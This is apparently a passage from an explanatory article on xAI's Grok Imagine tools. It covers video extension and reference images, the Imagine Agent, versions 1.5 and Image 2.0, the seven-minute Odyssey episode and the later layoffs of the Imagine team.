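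Ethan He did not say how xAI keeps the cost down. He did mention FramePack, a published method that keeps the most recent second in full and shrinks older footage more and more, so that the total stays within a fixed size. Suppose each second gets half as many tokens as the one after it. If the latest second has N tokens, the whole history has

N + N/2 + N/4 + N/8 + … < 2N

tokens, however long the video is. With N = 10,000, a 50-second history shrinks from 500,000 tokens to fewer than 20,000. The drawback is that old material almost disappears. In this example, a second of footage from ten seconds earlier gets about 10 tokens, far too few to store a face.

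One of the hosts asked why a company should not use the full history now and make processing it more efficient later. Developers of language models did much the same when they extended inputs from a few thousand tokens to a million or more. Ethan He called this a very good point but answered that long videos contain a lot of redundancy. If a character leaves after the first clip and returns in the last one, the model does not need information about her for the clips in between. The host may be right that using the full history will become practical, but half a million tokens is a lot to process just to keep one character's face consistent.

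Ethan He saw extension as a first step towards a "world model", by which he meant video that runs for a long time and reacts immediately to the user. Extension is still far from that, because the user has to wait for each new stretch of video. He said many creators loved extension anyway because it let them make longer videos.

### Reference images

Ethan He also helped build reference-to-video, a cheaper way to keep a character consistent. The user supplies up to seven pictures of people, objects or places, and the model works them into a new clip. One demonstration combined Tesla's Optimus robot, Albert Einstein and Ethan He.

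Pictures take far fewer tokens than video. With the compression in *Wan*, one 720p picture takes 3,600 tokens, so seven take 25,200, about as many as 1.2 seconds of video. A creator can also attach the same portrait to every clip. Errors in the face then don't build up from clip to clip, because the model always works from the original portrait.

But a portrait has no sound, so the character's voice may still change between clips. If the picture shows only the front of a coat, the model has to invent the back, perhaps differently each time. The user also has to choose the pictures. One of the hosts called the feature "cheating" and asked what happens when a story needs 100 references. Ethan He agreed that it was an intermediate solution. He thinks a model should be able to look back through a film, find where a character first appeared and use that footage.

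### The Imagine Agent

The user still plans the video when using extension and references, but in the Grok Imagine Agent beta, a language model plans it. It calls the image and video models as tools and joins the results with ordinary software, and the user can change parts by hand.

During the interview, the hosts asked the agent for a one-minute video. It generated frames, then started joining the material with FFmpeg, a free video-processing program. The result lasted 36 seconds. One host thought it was "so good", while the other said video agents were not very good yet. The short length looks like a planning error, because a program can measure a video's length exactly and the agent could have made more clips.

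Ethan He thought agents could do much more than join clips. If a creator wants text to appear at an exact moment, a video model may get it wrong, but editing software won't. He also argued that language models are better than most people at writing prompts for other models. But agents are expensive because they generate and refine many variations. He predicted that they would be "a big hit" by the end of 2026, once their videos were good enough for advertisements.

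One host had at first found the idea a little disappointing, since anyone could give an existing language model Grok as a tool. That is also a commercial problem for xAI, because such an agent could just as easily use a competitor's video model. The hosts complained that xAI undersold this work and had not published a blog post about the agent.

### Musk promises to double down

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs*. xAI then reorganised into four main divisions, including Imagine, led by co-founder Guodong Zhang. The other three worked on the Grok chatbot, on coding models and infrastructure, and on agents that automate company work.

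In late March, OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora, and Musk saw an opportunity. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) quoted him as writing "The next Grok Imagine release will be epic" and "We are doubling down." But other rivals were improving quickly, and by May a ByteDance model was 100 points ahead of Grok Imagine in Arena's text-to-video ranking.

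xAI was also losing staff. Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on Grok models and had left since the SpaceX deal, some by choice and others through layoffs or firings. Almost all of xAI's co-founders had gone too. Ethan He said he left to do research on language models that he could not do at xAI, and remarked that a company's priorities can change very fast.

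### Version 1.5

xAI gave developers a preview of Grok Imagine Video 1.5 in June and announced the general release on 16 June. It then withdrew the preview, according to Digital Today. The Decoder's *xAI updates Grok Imagine to 1.5* describes how the preview worked. A developer supplied a still image and a text prompt describing the camera movement, pace and mood, and the model animated the image. Developers could also join several shots into a longer scene with a consistent look.

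xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), which announced the general release, also presents 1.5 as an image-to-video model. Cloudflare's developer listing, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, is less clear. It mentions text input, editing and extension, but it categorizes the model as image-to-video, and its sample code supplies an image and requests a 12-second video.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
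|---|---|---|
| Clip length through the API | 1 to 15 seconds | 1 to 15 seconds |
| Frame size | 480p or 720p | 480p or 720p |
| Main input at launch | Text, a picture or a video | A picture with a prompt |
| Time for 6 seconds at 720p | More than 40 seconds | About 25 seconds (Fast version) |

*Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Is Now Available*, a notice from the reseller AdGreetz, gives the same limits for version 1.5 as before. It recommends clips of 5 to 8 seconds for the most stable results. It cites no test, but the advice fits the report of an early user of version 1.0, whose clip became "very messy at 10 seconds". The model may accept a request for 15 seconds but produce its best video in the first half.

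WinBuzzer's *AI Video* (2026) called the lack of 1080p the clearest obstacle to professional use. Generating video at 1080p takes much more computation, because a 1080p clip needs about five times as many attention pairs as a 720p clip.

xAI's claims for 1.5 answer the main complaints about version 1.0. It said speech was clearer and better synchronised, and that sound effects landed on the action. It also promised fewer warped shapes and "more believable weight and momentum" over the length of a clip. Generating picture and sound in one pass was not new, since Ethan He said version 0.9 already did so. The announcement gives no measurements of speech or motion and, unlike the one for version 1.0, cites no arena ranking.

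xAI gave figures only for speed. Version 1.5 Fast makes a six-second clip at 720p in about 25 seconds, compared with "40+ seconds" for the previous model. xAI described this as almost double the speed, but going from 40 seconds to 25 is a 60% increase, and the old model would have needed 50 seconds for the speed to have doubled.

The figure for the old model is plausible. If the 110-second average that *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported for version 1.0 was for 10-second clips at 720p, a six-second clip would have taken roughly 40 to 66 seconds, depending on how much of the computation was attention.

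The 25-second generation time applies to the Fast version, which xAI released on Grok's website and in its phone apps. xAI gave developers a model called grok-imagine-video-1.5 but didn't say how long it takes to generate a video. Fast versions often save time by taking fewer denoising steps, so the two may also differ in quality. Live video would require generating six seconds of footage in six seconds, and the Fast version takes more than four times that long.

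xAI also added folders for projects, a search function for a user's own pictures and videos, and the ability to run several agents at once. Running several attempts together can save more waiting than a faster model. If half of all clips are usable, four attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one good clip, in about the time of a single attempt if xAI has chips to spare. They also use four times as much computation.

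### Image 2.0

The next big release, Imagine Image 2.0, was for still pictures. On 8 August, it became the new "Quality Mode" on Grok's website and in its iOS and Android apps, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *全球第二：马斯克SpaceXAI推出Imagine Image 2.0* (2026). SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, said it concentrated on editing because the first picture is rarely the final one in real work.

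- A magic wand changes only the area the user points at.
- A segmentation tool selects an exact region for editing.
- Background removal exports a person or object with a transparent background.
- Users can combine up to five reference images in a single picture.
- Smart resizing fills in the missing parts when the user chooses a new shape.

Local editing addresses the weakness of redrawing a whole picture, as Aurora's design suggested, which can alter parts the user wanted to keep. SpaceXAI did not explain its method, but the usual way to prevent this is a mask, a map that marks each pixel as open to change or not. If o is the original picture, g the newly generated one, and m the mask, with 1 inside the chosen area and 0 outside, then

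result = m · g + (1 − m) · o.

Everything outside the selected area stays unchanged. Mask values between 0 and 1 along the edge blend the old and new parts. A mask can also preserve too much. For example, removing a lamp leaves its shadow on the wall unless the selected area includes the shadow.

SpaceXAI also claimed that Image 2.0 follows detailed instructions better, plans the layout of text, renders small lettering more clearly and keeps a subject consistent over several rounds of editing. These improvements could help with video too, because version 1.5 starts from a picture. If a shop sign in that picture is spelled correctly, the video model has correct letters to animate.

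Arena rankings for 7 August, cited by SpaceXAI, placed Image 2.0 second both at making pictures from text and at editing them, behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2. In February, xAI's image model had been fourth at making pictures from text, 74 points behind OpenAI's leading model. The new ranking is better evidence than a gallery chosen by the company, but a rank alone does not show whether the gap to OpenAI narrowed.

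### Seven minutes of the Odyssey

To promote version 1.5 in June, xAI showed how David Thompson had made a trailer for Homer's *Odyssey*, which it said was made "entirely with Grok Imagine 1.5". In July, Musk promised a full-length film before the end of the year. In October, he instead shared the first episode of a series, as Loupia (2026) pointed out in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée*.

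The episode came out on 23 October and runs for seven minutes. EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026) names Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker as collaborators. They edited it from clips generated by Imagine. Each clip can last at most 15 seconds, so the episode needed at least 28, and probably many more, since editors usually cut more often than that. At the rate Ethan He gave for Cosmos, a model would need 4 to 5 million tokens to keep the whole episode in context.

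gen-ai.news' *Grok releases the first seven minutes of its AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (2026) found the scenes consistent enough to follow and free of the most jarring faults of earlier AI films. It also reported that reviewers missed a distinct artistic vision and any feeling for human experience. The consistency is real progress on the 50-second film that promoted version 1.0, but it is hard to know how much of it came from the model. A studio can discard every clip in which Odysseus has the wrong face, and nobody has said how many clips this one discarded.

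### The team shrinks

Less than three weeks after the episode, the company laid off about 60 people, most of the Imagine team. They had worked in what The Information called the SpaceX Super Intelligence group. 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, a Chinese summary of the news, adds that a few employees stayed to keep the tool running and that its future was uncertain. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the company was moving its resources to AI coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot.

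By late November, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Musk had warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" could get them fired, and had suggested that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities.

A free video tool is an obvious target under that policy because it uses chips that SpaceX could otherwise rent to paying customers. In January, users were making about 480 videos a second.

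In early December 2026, Grok Imagine remained available, and version 1.5 appeared to be its newest video model. A single clip was still limited to 15 seconds and 720p.
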